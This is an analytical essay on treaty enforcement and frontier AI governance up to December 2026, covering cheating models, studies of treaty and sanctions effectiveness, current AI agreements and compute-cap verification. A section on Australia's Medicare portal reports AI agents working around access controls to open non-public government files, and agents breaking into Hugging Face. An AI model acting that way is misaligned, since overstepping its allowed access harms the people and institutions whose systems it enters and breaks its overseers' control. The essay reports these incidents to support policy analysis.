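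Downs and colleagues used the same kind of model to show why deeper treaties need harsher punishment. In their example, two countries with tariffs of 100 per cent agree to lower them, and a country that breaks the treaty faces high tariffs for a set number of rounds. With d at 0.95, a treaty that lowers tariffs by 5 per cent needs two rounds of punishment. Even permanent punishment cannot sustain a reduction of more than about 37 per cent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty. The offender must also lose at least as much from the punishment as it gained from the breach, which may be more than the harm to the victim. World Trade Organization members may retaliate only up to the amount of the harm, so their retaliation can be too small to deter a profitable breach.

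### When cheating could win a lasting lead

In the basic model, a state that cheats loses its advantage when the other state finds out. That is plausible for tariffs, but a state that secretly develops a powerful technology may keep its lead even after it is discovered. Some people expect frontier AI to offer such a lead.

Let q be the chance that the cheater has a lasting lead by the time it is detected, and suppose this lead is worth 20 a round. The cheater's expected payoff after detection is then 20q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + 18q, a round instead of 2. The table shows how much weight a government must give the next round for restraint to hold.

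| Chance of a lasting lead (q) | Detection after one round | Detection after four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| 0.20 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 0.25 | No weight is enough | No weight is enough |

When q is above about 0.22, a cheating government expects more than 6 per round even after the other side finds out. Cheating then yields a higher payoff than restraint at every stage, so a patient government has as much reason to cheat as an impatient one.

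Slow detection also gives a cheater more time to gain a lasting lead. If the chance of gaining one is 6 per cent in each hidden round, q reaches about 0.22 after four rounds and 0.27 after five. The agreement then could not last if inspectors needed five years to find a violation, however severely the other state responded.

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody can measure a government's payoffs this precisely. Leads also tend to be shorter than governments hope or fear. The United States, for example, was the only country with atomic bombs for just four years.

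A danger that threatens both states can make restraint easier to sustain. Suppose the winning technology has a chance c of causing a disaster that leaves both with nothing from then on. The lead is then worth 20(1 − c) a round. If c is 0.5, the lead is worth 10, and the limit on q rises from 0.22 to 0.5. If c is above 0.7, the lead is worth less than mutual restraint, so a sufficiently patient government would not cheat even if it were certain to win. If the disaster would make each state lose 80 a round instead of leaving it with nothing, that threshold falls from 0.7 to 0.14.

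But both governments have to believe in the danger. If the disaster would mean a loss of 80 a round, a government that puts the chance at 2 per cent values the lead at 18, while one that puts it at 20 per cent values it at nothing. The first may still cheat, and the second has reason to fear that it will. A government that expects its rival to race regardless faces the danger even if it shows restraint, so it may prefer to be ahead.

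### Why governments may not punish

With two states, the threat to respond is easy to believe. In the example above, if S is 0, the victim of a breach gets 2 instead of 0 by abandoning the limit too, so responding is in its interest.

The threat is weaker in larger groups. Suppose ten countries each spend $5 billion a year to reduce mercury pollution, and each country's effort is worth $1 billion to every one of the ten, including itself. If all take part, each receives $10 billion in benefits for $5 billion in costs, a net gain of $5 billion. If one stops paying, it still gains $9 billion from the others' work, while their net gain falls to $4 billion each. The nine could end the programme in response, but that would cost them $36 billion a year in total and the offender only $9 billion. They would do better to continue without it, so a government that foresees this has little reason to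 fear the threat.

Scott Barrett, an economist who studies environmental treaties, argued centrally in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that a threat deters only if the other parties would still want to carry it out after the breach, when they could negotiate and forgive the offender instead. He concluded that treaties meeting this test often have few parties or achieve little. Trade bans like those in the Montreal Protocol can avoid the problem by hurting outsiders more than members.

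Even a narrower punishment, such as a sanction aimed only at the offender, burdens the governments that impose it but also benefits those that don't, so each may wait for another to act.

### Do treaties constrain states or select them?

If states mostly sign treaties they already intend to keep, comparing members with non-members will exaggerate the treaty's effect. Two groups of researchers tested this on Article VIII of the treaty that governs the International Monetary Fund (IMF). A country that accepts the article promises not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions with foreigners.

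Simmons estimated in 2000 that accepting Article VIII made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005), von Stein reanalysed her data, which covered up to 133 countries between 1967 and 1997. Signatories imposed restrictions in about 26 per cent of the years observed, compared with 76 per cent for other countries. But much of the change came before countries signed. The share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent in the four years or so before signature. The IMF usually urged countries to sign only after they had removed most of their restrictions.

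von Stein compared this with a drug trial in which patients choose for themselves whether to take the drug. The people who take it may differ from the rest in ways that also affect their health. In the same way, a government committed to open markets might both sign Article VIII and avoid restrictions, and no dataset records that commitment directly. She built a statistical model that estimated the link between these unmeasured causes of signing and later behaviour. It reduced the treaty's estimated effect to about 13 percentage points, and she concluded that the legal promise had little power of its own.

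Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can do both, since governments that expect to comply are more likely to sign, and signing then gives them more to lose by changing their minds. They also found that one variable in von Stein's model almost perfectly identified which countries had already signed, so her method could not produce reliable estimates. When they kept the rest of her model but assumed that no unmeasured causes linked signing with later restrictions, the estimates rose by only three or four points. Most of the gap between 13 and 27 came from other choices, especially how each model treated the time since a country's last restriction.

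They then compared signatories with similar countries that had not signed. They could observe 66 countries before and after signing, and they matched between 42 and 47 of these with non-signatories that had the same record of restrictions over the previous four years and similar economies, trade policies and political systems. In the year after signing, signatories were 24.2 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions than the countries they were matched with. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 3.9 to 43.1 points, so the effect could be small or very large.

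Simmons and Hopkins have the stronger case, although their matching cannot rule out unmeasured differences between countries. But even their estimate is only about half of the raw 50-point gap between signatories and other countries, so much of what looks like compliance probably reflects which countries chose to sign. The stakes were also modest, because restricting payments may worry investors but does not give a country a military advantage over a rival.

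### What 224 studies found

The broadest test so far is *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), in which Hoffman, Baral and colleagues searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured the effects of many kinds of treaty. They combined 199 estimates from the 82 studies that reported enough detail, which covered 53 treaties.

In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for governments, Poirier and Hoffman report that only trade and finance treaties consistently had the effects their parties intended. Researchers found no measurable benefit from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea or security, and studies linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for diplomatic rewards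 and face few consequences if they break them.

Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only treaty design feature associated with better results. The researchers counted a treaty as having enforcement if it provided for a specific penalty, such as a fine or expulsion, that a court, committee or other legal authority could impose. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Mathieu Poirier, one of the researchers, said in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement. He added that treaties negotiated by fewer than about five countries seemed to do better than those negotiated by hundreds.

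The researchers planned to examine enforcement before they began the study, according to their published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, so they are less likely to have tried many features and reported the one that happened to fit. But governments did not add penalties to treaties at random. They may accept penalties most readily where they already expect to comply, which would make enforcement look more useful than it is. They may also insist on penalties where the temptation to cheat is greatest, which would make enforcement look less useful than it is.

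The findings for security treaties are especially hard to interpret. Economists can count imports before and after a trade agreement, but nobody can observe how many countries would have built nuclear weapons without the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A failure to find an effect is also weaker evidence when there are few good studies. The researchers compared results by how clearly each differed from zero, which depends partly on how much data a study has, and economists have a great deal of data on trade. Even for trade, the results depend on the method used. Andrew Rose found little evidence in 2004 that membership of the World Trade Organization increased trade, while Arvind Subramanian and Shang-Jin Wei found a strong but uneven effect in 2007.

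The synthesis also suggests that treaties work partly through the political process of making them. In Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, Steven Hoffman writes that studies measuring effects from ratification found much smaller ones than studies measuring from signature, and that studies measuring from entry into force found none. He attributes the difference to the attention and social pressure that surround negotiations. Selection is another possible explanation, because governments that change their policy before they are bound, as many did before accepting Article VIII, leave little for the treaty to change later.

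### How often sanctions work

If enforcement helps, it matters whether governments can make penalties effective. The best-known evidence comes from the dispute between Gary Hufbauer and Robert Pape over past sanctions. Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott gave each case two scores from one to four, one for how far the target changed its policy and one for how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the scores and counted a result of nine or more as a success. In the 1990 edition of their study, 40 of 115 cases were successes.

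Pape applied a stricter standard in 1997. The target had to concede a significant part of what the other side wanted, and there could be no more convincing explanation for the concession. *The Sanctions Dud*, in The Wilson Quarterly, recounts that he found direct or indirect use of force had settled eighteen of the forty cases, and that in eight the target never made the concessions demanded. Six were trade disputes, which he did not count as sanctions for political ends, and he considered three too unclear to classify, which left five successes.

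Elliott answered that sanctions can help achieve a goal alongside military pressure or diplomacy. Pape (1998) defended his count in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. They were partly answering different questions, because Pape asked whether sanctions could replace force. His stricter test is more relevant for a government that cannot safely use force against a nuclear power. But it is less informative about modest demands, where sanctions only have to make a breach unprofitable.

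In the third edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007) found that the success of sanctions varied with what they demanded. The overall success rate was still about a third, but sanctions seeking a modest policy change, such as the release of a prisoner, succeeded in 22 of 43 episodes, compared with four of 19 for those meant to stop a military adventure. Drury (1998) had reanalysed the earlier data in *Revisiting "Economic Sanctions Reconsidered"* and found problems that significantly affected the study's policy advice, so governments should be cautious about following it.

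Larger datasets have not settled the argument. The Global Sanctions Data Base, which Gabriel Felbermayr and other economists introduced in 2020, covered 729 cases between 1950 and 2016. They found that the success rate of sanctions rose until about 1995 and then fell. But they judged success largely from official statements and press reports, and governments that impose sanctions have a reason to call them successful.

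Most counts also leave out threats that worked. A government that gives in to a threat of sanctions never suffers them, so the remaining cases are those where the target was willing to resist. To reduce this bias, Clifton Morgan, Navin Bapat and Yoshiharu Kobayashi included threats as well as imposed sanctions in a dataset of 1,412 cases between 1945 and 2005. The political scientist Daniel Drezner had found in 2003 that threats alone often secured larger concessions than imposed sanctions. Low success rates for imposed sanctions therefore do not show that potential offenders ignore the threat of them.

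The National Interest's *Serious About Sanctions* argues that sanctions work better against allies, because allies expect fewer future conflicts and worry less that a concession will be used against them. Its examples include American financial pressure on Britain and France during the 1956 Suez crisis, and on allies considering nuclear weapons in the 1970s. By the same reasoning, the United States and China would each have reason to resist giving in to the other, even over a breach that neither considered worth a long dispute.

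## What have states agreed to on frontier AI so far?

As of December 2026, no treaty in force limits the power of the AI systems that states or companies may build. Governments have written one treaty on AI, but too few have ratified it for it to take effect. Their other promises about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, are political commitments or proposals for talks.

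| Item | Status in December 2026 | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Treaty, not yet in force | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel | Political | Talks on risks; contact in emergencies |
| Trump-Xi understanding | Probably political | Human involvement in military decisions |
| French-led declaration | Political | Risk assessments and warnings |
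| UN framework convention | Proposed by Singapore | Principles and institutions |
| Framework with independent oversight | Proposed by the UN Secretary-General | Managing AI risks |
| Instrument on autonomous weapons | Talks until 2028 | Content and legal force undecided |

### A treaty waiting for ratifications

The Council of Europe (2024) opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. By late October 2026, twenty states and the EU had signed it, according to the Dutch government database Overheid.nl (*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). The signatories include the United States, Britain, Japan and Canada, but not China. Only the EU had ratified the convention, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026).

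The convention enters into force at least three months after its fifth ratification, and at least three of the five must come from Council of Europe members. Even if the missing ratifications all arrived in December 2026, it could not enter into force before April 2027. Until it does, signatories do not have to carry it out. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, they only have to avoid acts that would defeat its object and purpose, and a signatory can end that duty by making clear that it will not join.

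The convention would do little to restrain frontier AI even if it were in force. It requires governments to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when public authorities use AI. Each party may either apply the same principles to private companies or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose to apply the principles, and Ukraine chose other measures. The convention sets no limit on a system's capability or the computing power used to train it. Under Article 16, each party is to assess for itself whether certain uses need a ban.

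Article 3 also contains wide exemptions. The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, although these must still comply with international law. It exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company could therefore train a very powerful model for months before most of the convention's duties applied.

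Each party appoints its own independent overseer and reports to a conference of the parties within two years of joining, then periodically. The conference can make recommendations, but it has no inspectors and cannot penalize a breach. Under Article 29, parties settle disputes by negotiation or "any other peaceful means of their choice", so no party can take another to court without the other's agreement. A party can leave on three to four months' notice.

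### What Trump and Xi agreed

During President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a formal dialogue on AI, and Beijing confirmed the plan (South China Morning Post, *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms*, 2026). Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' accounts of the summit and found that both claimed stability but meant different things by it.

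After they met again in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

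The United States and the Soviet Union made more precise commitments during the Cold War. They set up their hotline in 1963 through a signed memorandum, and in 1971 they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. A government that hid such an accident would have broken the 1971 agreement. The 2026 arrangement states no duty to report anything, so it is hard to see how either party could breach it by staying silent. The channel may still be useful in a crisis. Lee Jae-min, a law professor in Seoul, thinks emergency safeguards may be the minimum common ground available (Lee (2026), in *Can a US-China AI hotline prevent the unthinkable?*).

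On 20 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described a further understanding from a meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions from the same television interview. The first is that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and the second is that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". An AI decision to destroy a single lorry without human involvement would violate the first version but probably not the second.

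No written statement released after the talks mentions the understanding, according to VOA. It could still be binding, as Norway's oral promise about Greenland was, if the two presidents intended to create legal obligations.

The evidence for such an intention is weak. Norway's minister was answering a specific Danish request, and Qatar and Bahrain had signed minutes. Here the public has only Bessent's summary of what two other people said, and his two versions differ. The United States was also opposing binding rules on autonomous weapons in Geneva that same night. American law requires the government to write down any binding oral agreement and send it to Congress, so a document of that kind would be strong evidence that Trump meant to make a binding agreement.

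Bessent's public remarks also did not by themselves bind the United States in the way that French ministers' statements bound France over nuclear tests. In 2006 the International Court of Justice accepted that ministers can sometimes commit their states on matters within their own field, but a treasury secretary does not run military operations. Bessent was also reporting a deal rather than making a promise.

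The understanding is therefore probably a political commitment. If China let software launch an attack, the United States could protest or respond with retorsion, but the breach would not justify breaking a treaty with China as a countermeasure. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That was also a political commitment, but both governments published it, so each can at least quote the other's words.

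### Declarations and proposals

In November 2026, Canada, Japan, Norway, the Netherlands, Bahrain and other states endorsed a French-led declaration, as did companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Cohere. Global News reports that the signatories promised to work on a common way of managing risk, to accept principles of responsibility and accountability, and to share more information, including early warnings of "serious cyber and AI control incidents". They also plan a public repository of risk assessments in a standard format, which would let outsiders compare models.

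The declaration is not binding. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, did not object to its contents but said that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. His criticism is fair for companies that would rather hide an incident, but an agreed format and a known contact could still save time for those willing to report one.

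In September, more than twenty countries and the EU signed a declaration led by Finland and Norway that called for binding international oversight of frontier AI. On 26 September, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, asked the UN General Assembly to consider a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards" (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). He also suggested an institution that would do for AI some of what the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology. He thought great-power rivalry and the money at stake made it too late to call for a halt.

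A framework convention sets out principles and institutions first and leaves most detailed obligations for later. That makes the convention easier to join, but agreeing on the obligations can be slow. Governments adopted the UN climate convention in 1992, and the first binding limits on emissions took effect only in 2005, under the Kyoto Protocol.

At a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments to establish a framework for managing AI risks by 2027, backed by independent and credible oversight, according to The Brussels Times. *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (LaForge and Orr, 2026) reports that more than thirty political leaders have endorsed a call for an international AI agency.

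The talks on autonomous weapons show how such proposals can stall when governments start to draft. Since 2014 governments have discussed these weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed that a conference in Geneva in November 2026 should launch negotiations on new rules, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly a hundred countries wanted a binding treaty, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text.

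Magnus Løvold, who works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, described the last night of the conference in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). The majority first gave up a mandate for a binding "protocol" and proposed an "instrument" with binding and non-binding parts. At about 2 a.m., the draft still included an instruction to "negotiate" and a mention of prohibitions. Russia objected to both, and they were gone by 3:30. The parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028 and left open whether it would be binding.

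The majority could write a treaty elsewhere, as other governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty.

### The agent in Australia's Medicare portal

States without an AI treaty still owe each other duties under general international law. An incident in Australia shows how far these duties reach. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent accessed non-public statistics held by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026).

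An OpenAI agent was researching health spending during an internal evaluation. It worked around access controls on Australia's Medicare website, opened non-public files and wrote files onto an internal server, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files*. OpenAI says the agent saw only aggregate statistics and file names, and neither the company nor the government has found evidence that it reached patient records. The company admitted that its models "took actions we did not intend", according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

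To bring a claim against the United States, Australia would first have to name a rule that the United States had broken. The ban on intervention in another state's affairs requires coercion, and the agent did not coerce anyone by looking up health spending. Australia could instead argue that the intrusion violated its sovereignty. France regards another state's cyberattack on French systems as a violation of sovereignty, but Britain denies that cyber operations are subject to a separate sovereignty rule.

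Either argument also requires Australia to attribute the intrusion to the United States. OpenAI is a private company, and nothing made public suggests that American officials instructed it or controlled the evaluation. The case would be different if an American intelligence agency had run the agent. A state is responsible for officials who exceed their orders, and it would be strange if a state could avoid responsibility by giving the same task to software. No international court has decided such a case.

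Australia's better argument is that the United States failed to exercise due diligence. The Corfu Channel judgment supports such a duty, but its reach in cyberspace is disputed. In 2015 a UN group that included American and Chinese experts agreed, as a voluntary norm, that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber acts.

Australia could also cite the Oxford Process, a group of international lawyers that has published statements on how existing law applies to cyber operations. More than a hundred leading specialists signed each statement, according to Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI*, but they express the views of lawyers, not governments. The statements on health care also mainly address attacks that disrupt medical services, which the agent did not do.

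Australia would then have to show that American authorities knew, or should have known, about the danger. That would be hard to show for June, when OpenAI itself had not noticed the intrusion. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, and the break-in was reported to the FBI, according to Mondaq's *Frontier AI Meets Frontier Cyberlaw* (2026). After that, the government could hardly call such an event unforeseeable, but this does not prove what it knew in June.

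The delay might give Australia a stronger claim. If American officials learned of the intrusion in August and said nothing, their silence would resemble Albania's failure to warn the British ships. There is no public evidence that they knew, and the relevant records belong to OpenAI and American agencies.

It is debatable whether the United States had taken reasonable steps. According to Tam's *United States*, federal policy relied largely on voluntary safeguards, and bills to require audits and incident reports had not become law. Since January 2026, however, California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. The United States could point to that law and to its criminal laws against hacking. Australia could answer that California's definition of a critical incident mostly covers death, injury or catastrophic risk, and that companies report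 to a Californian office, not to the affected foreign government. Now that the July intrusions have happened, the next victim of a similar incident would have a stronger case than Australia does.

If Australia proved all this, it could ask for an acknowledgement, assurances against repetition and the cost of its investigation. To recover that cost, it would also have to show that better American rules would probably have prevented the intrusion. Australia has no obvious court in which to bring the claim. The United States no longer accepts the optional clause, and the Council of Europe's convention, which Australia has not signed, does not provide a court.

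On the known facts, a claim against the United States would probably fail. Australia has a better chance against OpenAI, which has no state immunity. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese took his complaint directly to its chief executive, Sam Altman. Mondaq suggests that a victim in an American court might rely on the rule that those who carry on abnormally dangerous activities must pay for the harm, even if they were careful. It is uncertain whether judges would apply that rule to AI agents.

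Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the State Department, and Beatrice Walton think existing efforts are not enough. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (2026), they argue that technology company leaders' warnings call for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. The Medicare case supports their argument. Expert statements like those Koh helped produce can clarify what due diligence requires, but a treaty could oblige governments to make companies contain their tests and report an intrusion within days.

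### Why both governments resist binding limits

Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, although he also wants to watch it carefully, according to VOA. Bessent gives a strategic reason, calling the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he says attackers are already using. In his view, the understanding about military decisions was acceptable because it had nothing to do with this competition. A limit on training more capable systems would clearly affect that competition.

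In its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, China's government supported a role for the United Nations and opposed the use of technological monopolies to hold other countries back. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators say that Washington wanted talks because it fears losing its lead, and they expect it to tighten its restrictions on China whatever happens. On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad.

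Garekar reports that Balakrishnan, a Singaporean minister, said in New York that China missed the industrial revolution, then suffered more than a century of humiliation and unequal treaties, and so has "absolutely no intention" of missing AI. This is his interpretation, not a refusal by China, but it helps explain why Beijing might distrust a limit that the United States proposed.

Some developing countries have had a similar suspicion. Renata Dwan, who helped negotiate the UN's 2024 agreement on digital cooperation, told the podcast host Goldberg that these countries asked whether talk of AI safety was a way to deny them the technology. They feared a repeat of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's unequal terms. Dwan thinks governments have since moved closer together on safety.

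The American and Chinese objections are hard to satisfy with the same limit. A cap at today's level would preserve the American lead that China wants to close, but letting China catch up before the cap applied would erase the advantage that the United States considers its best defence.

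## How could an agreement limiting frontier AI be enforced against a state that refuses?

Suppose the United States and China overcome these objections and, with thirty other countries, sign a treaty that caps the computation anyone may use to train an AI model at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Recent proposals range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. Two years later, one of the two puts up a large building beside a hydroelectric dam. The other has satellite pictures of unusual cooling equipment there, and an engineer who left the project says the project is training a model above the cap. The suspected state replies that it uses the building for weather forecasting, but it refuses an inspection and rejects any tribunal.

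A cap on training compute is a stand-in for the danger governments fear. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, focus on verifying compute because researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to check anything closer to that danger. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, adds that a cap would not stop progress, since better data and algorithms would keep improving the models trained under it. But because the cap is a number, the parties can at least argue about whether someone exceeded it.

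### What the accuser can know

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides verification into three tasks: ensuring that declared chips aren't used to break the rules, tracking new chips into declared buildings, and finding undeclared chips.

Declared chips are the easiest to check. Inspectors can watch them with tamper-proof cameras, measure their power use and network traffic, use security features in the chips, and rerun part of a declared job to see whether it gives the same result. If doubts remain, they can have the power cut. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to work technically, but they do not assess legal or commercial obstacles. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that developers' own reports cannot replace outside oversight.

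Undeclared chips are much harder to find. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research institute Epoch AI has located buildings that hold about 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and has traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. More work could probably trace many of the others, but perhaps a million would remain unaccounted for.

Satellites can help find large data centres, but small ones are harder to spot. A facility with 10,000 chips as fast as Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers that are unusual for a building of its size. One with 1,000 chips can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program that searches satellite images for data centres. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its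 sample but missed all four smaller ones.

How much a small hidden site matters depends on the cap. The table assumes the chips run at 40 per cent of their top speed.

| Hidden chips (H100 equivalents) | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁶ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 1 month | 10 months |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 10 months | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 month | 8 years | 80 years |
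| 100 | 10 months | 80 years | 800 years |

A violator would need close to 10,000 chips to exceed a training cap of 10²⁶ FLOP within a year, and a data center of that size is about large enough for satellites to find. Exceeding a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in the same time would take about a hundred chips. A lower cap prohibits a larger number of dangerous models but is harder to enforce.

Progress in algorithms also makes a cap on computing power harder to enforce. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If that continued, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁴ in about four and a half years. The parties would have to lower the cap to keep forbidding the same capabilities, and then look for much smaller data centers.

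A state that tries to hide a site can also defeat some of these methods. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. A cluster that large could exceed the cap in a month.

### Whether anyone could check China

David Sacks, a leading AI adviser to President Trump, rejected an agreement limiting frontier AI in September 2026. "We don't have trust and we can't verify," he told Fox News, according to the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). He contrasted AI with the US-Soviet nuclear rivalry and said China had already refused to slow down.

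Daley (2026) overstates how much the Cold War comparison supports his argument in *Proving the Negative*. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. The paper points out that both numbers reflected how much doubt each government would accept, rather than the science of detecting explosions. That year the two countries gave up on banning underground tests and banned all others. In 1972 they agreed to limit missile launchers without on-site inspections, because they could count silos by satellite.

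Sacks is right that nobody can prove China has no hidden chips. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) lists the burden of proving such negative claims among the main difficulties. But an agreement does not need that proof if inspectors can find violations large enough to matter in time to respond. That looks possible for a cap of 10²⁶ if the parties accept inspectors and track new chips. For a cap of 10²⁴, Sacks has the stronger argument.

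Daley warns that inspectors who measure how a data centre uses its chips may also learn how a company trains its best models, or how quickly a government could mobilise computing power in a war. The inspected state therefore restricts access, which leaves more doubt about compliance, and politicians who dislike the agreement use that doubt to demand more access. Better analytical tools can make this worse, because they let inspectors extract more secrets from the same data. Daley wants the parties to test beforehand what each inspection method reveals besides compliance, and to let the inspected state check what inspectors collected and kept.

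Chinese and Western researchers have begun to work together on verification. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026) describes methods based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and says that they vary in maturity and need further testing. The accuser in the hypothetical case would be better off if both governments had tested these methods before the dispute began.

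### Judges and inspectors

Finke reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. The fastest planned for a one-gigawatt data centre, which would use about as much power as a nuclear reactor produces, is due to take twelve. If the accuser spots the construction when it starts, it has roughly four to twelve months before training can begin. If the suspect uses an existing data centre with 100,000 chips, it needs only the month for training.

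Courts seldom work at that speed, as these cases show.

| Case | Time to a temporary order | Time to a final ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Nicaragua against the United States | 1 month | 2 years and 2 months |
| Philippines against China | None requested | 3 years and 6 months |
| The Gambia against Myanmar | 10 weeks | 7 years |
| Ukraine against Russia (Genocide Convention) | 18 days | Still pending |
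| Air Services, United States and France | None | 5 months after both agreed to arbitrate |

The United States and China have not accepted the International Court of Justice's general jurisdiction, so a state that accused either of them of breaking an AI treaty could sue only if the treaty had a clause allowing it. If it did, the Court might within a few weeks order the accused state to stop training. That would be fast enough, but governments have obeyed only about half of such orders. A final ruling would almost certainly come after training had finished, though it could still establish what the accused state owed, and other governments could cite it for years.

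Some draft treaties give the decision to a political body that can act in days. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that AI far more capable than humans would kill everyone. The draft would ban training AI with more than 10²⁴ operations and have a new international agency monitor any cluster with computing power equivalent to more than 16 H100 chips. The drafters say they are not experts in international law and offer the text as an illustration.

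Under the draft agreement, a suspected party must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and answer it within five days. The agency's 15-member Executive Council can then order a challenge inspection by majority vote, and the inspected state must open the site within 24 hours. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats on the Executive Council but no veto.

Two rules could delay an inspection. The Council needs two-thirds of its members present to vote, so six governments could prevent a vote by staying away. The suspected state must also approve the inspectors. The agency is supposed to keep lists of approved inspectors, but a state that approves none could block the inspection, much as Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania blocked the commissions under their peace treaties. A default list of inspectors would prevent this.

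The suspected state could still refuse to let inspectors in, but everyone could see that the refusal was a breach, and the accuser would no longer have to reveal how it obtained its pictures or where the engineer is living. This may be the main benefit of a right of inspection in the hypothetical case. A treaty could strengthen that right by imposing the same penalties for refusing an inspection as for an illegal training run.

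Aaron Scher and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Soares leads, published a similar agreement in November 2025. It has the same training limits and also relies on moving chips into monitored buildings. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the agreement requires operators to turn off chips that inspectors cannot check well enough and to prove they stay off.

Otto Barten proposed a different design, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, in *Time* magazine in 2024. Its members, including at least the United States and China, would promise to halt unsafe training once AI came too close to escaping human control. They could keep developing AI until then, which should make the treaty easier to sign. But it would be harder to enforce, because an accused state could dispute whether that point had arrived as well as what it was doing at the suspected site. Government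 AI safety institutes would help judge whether the point had arrived, and the American and Chinese institutes might disagree.

### The Security Council and countermeasures

The accusing state could bring the case to the UN Security Council within a day, but the accused state could veto any action that same day. A snapback arrangement like the one for Iran would avoid the veto, but both states would have to vote in advance for sanctions that might be imposed on them. They would also have to refrain from obstructing the body that supervised those sanctions.

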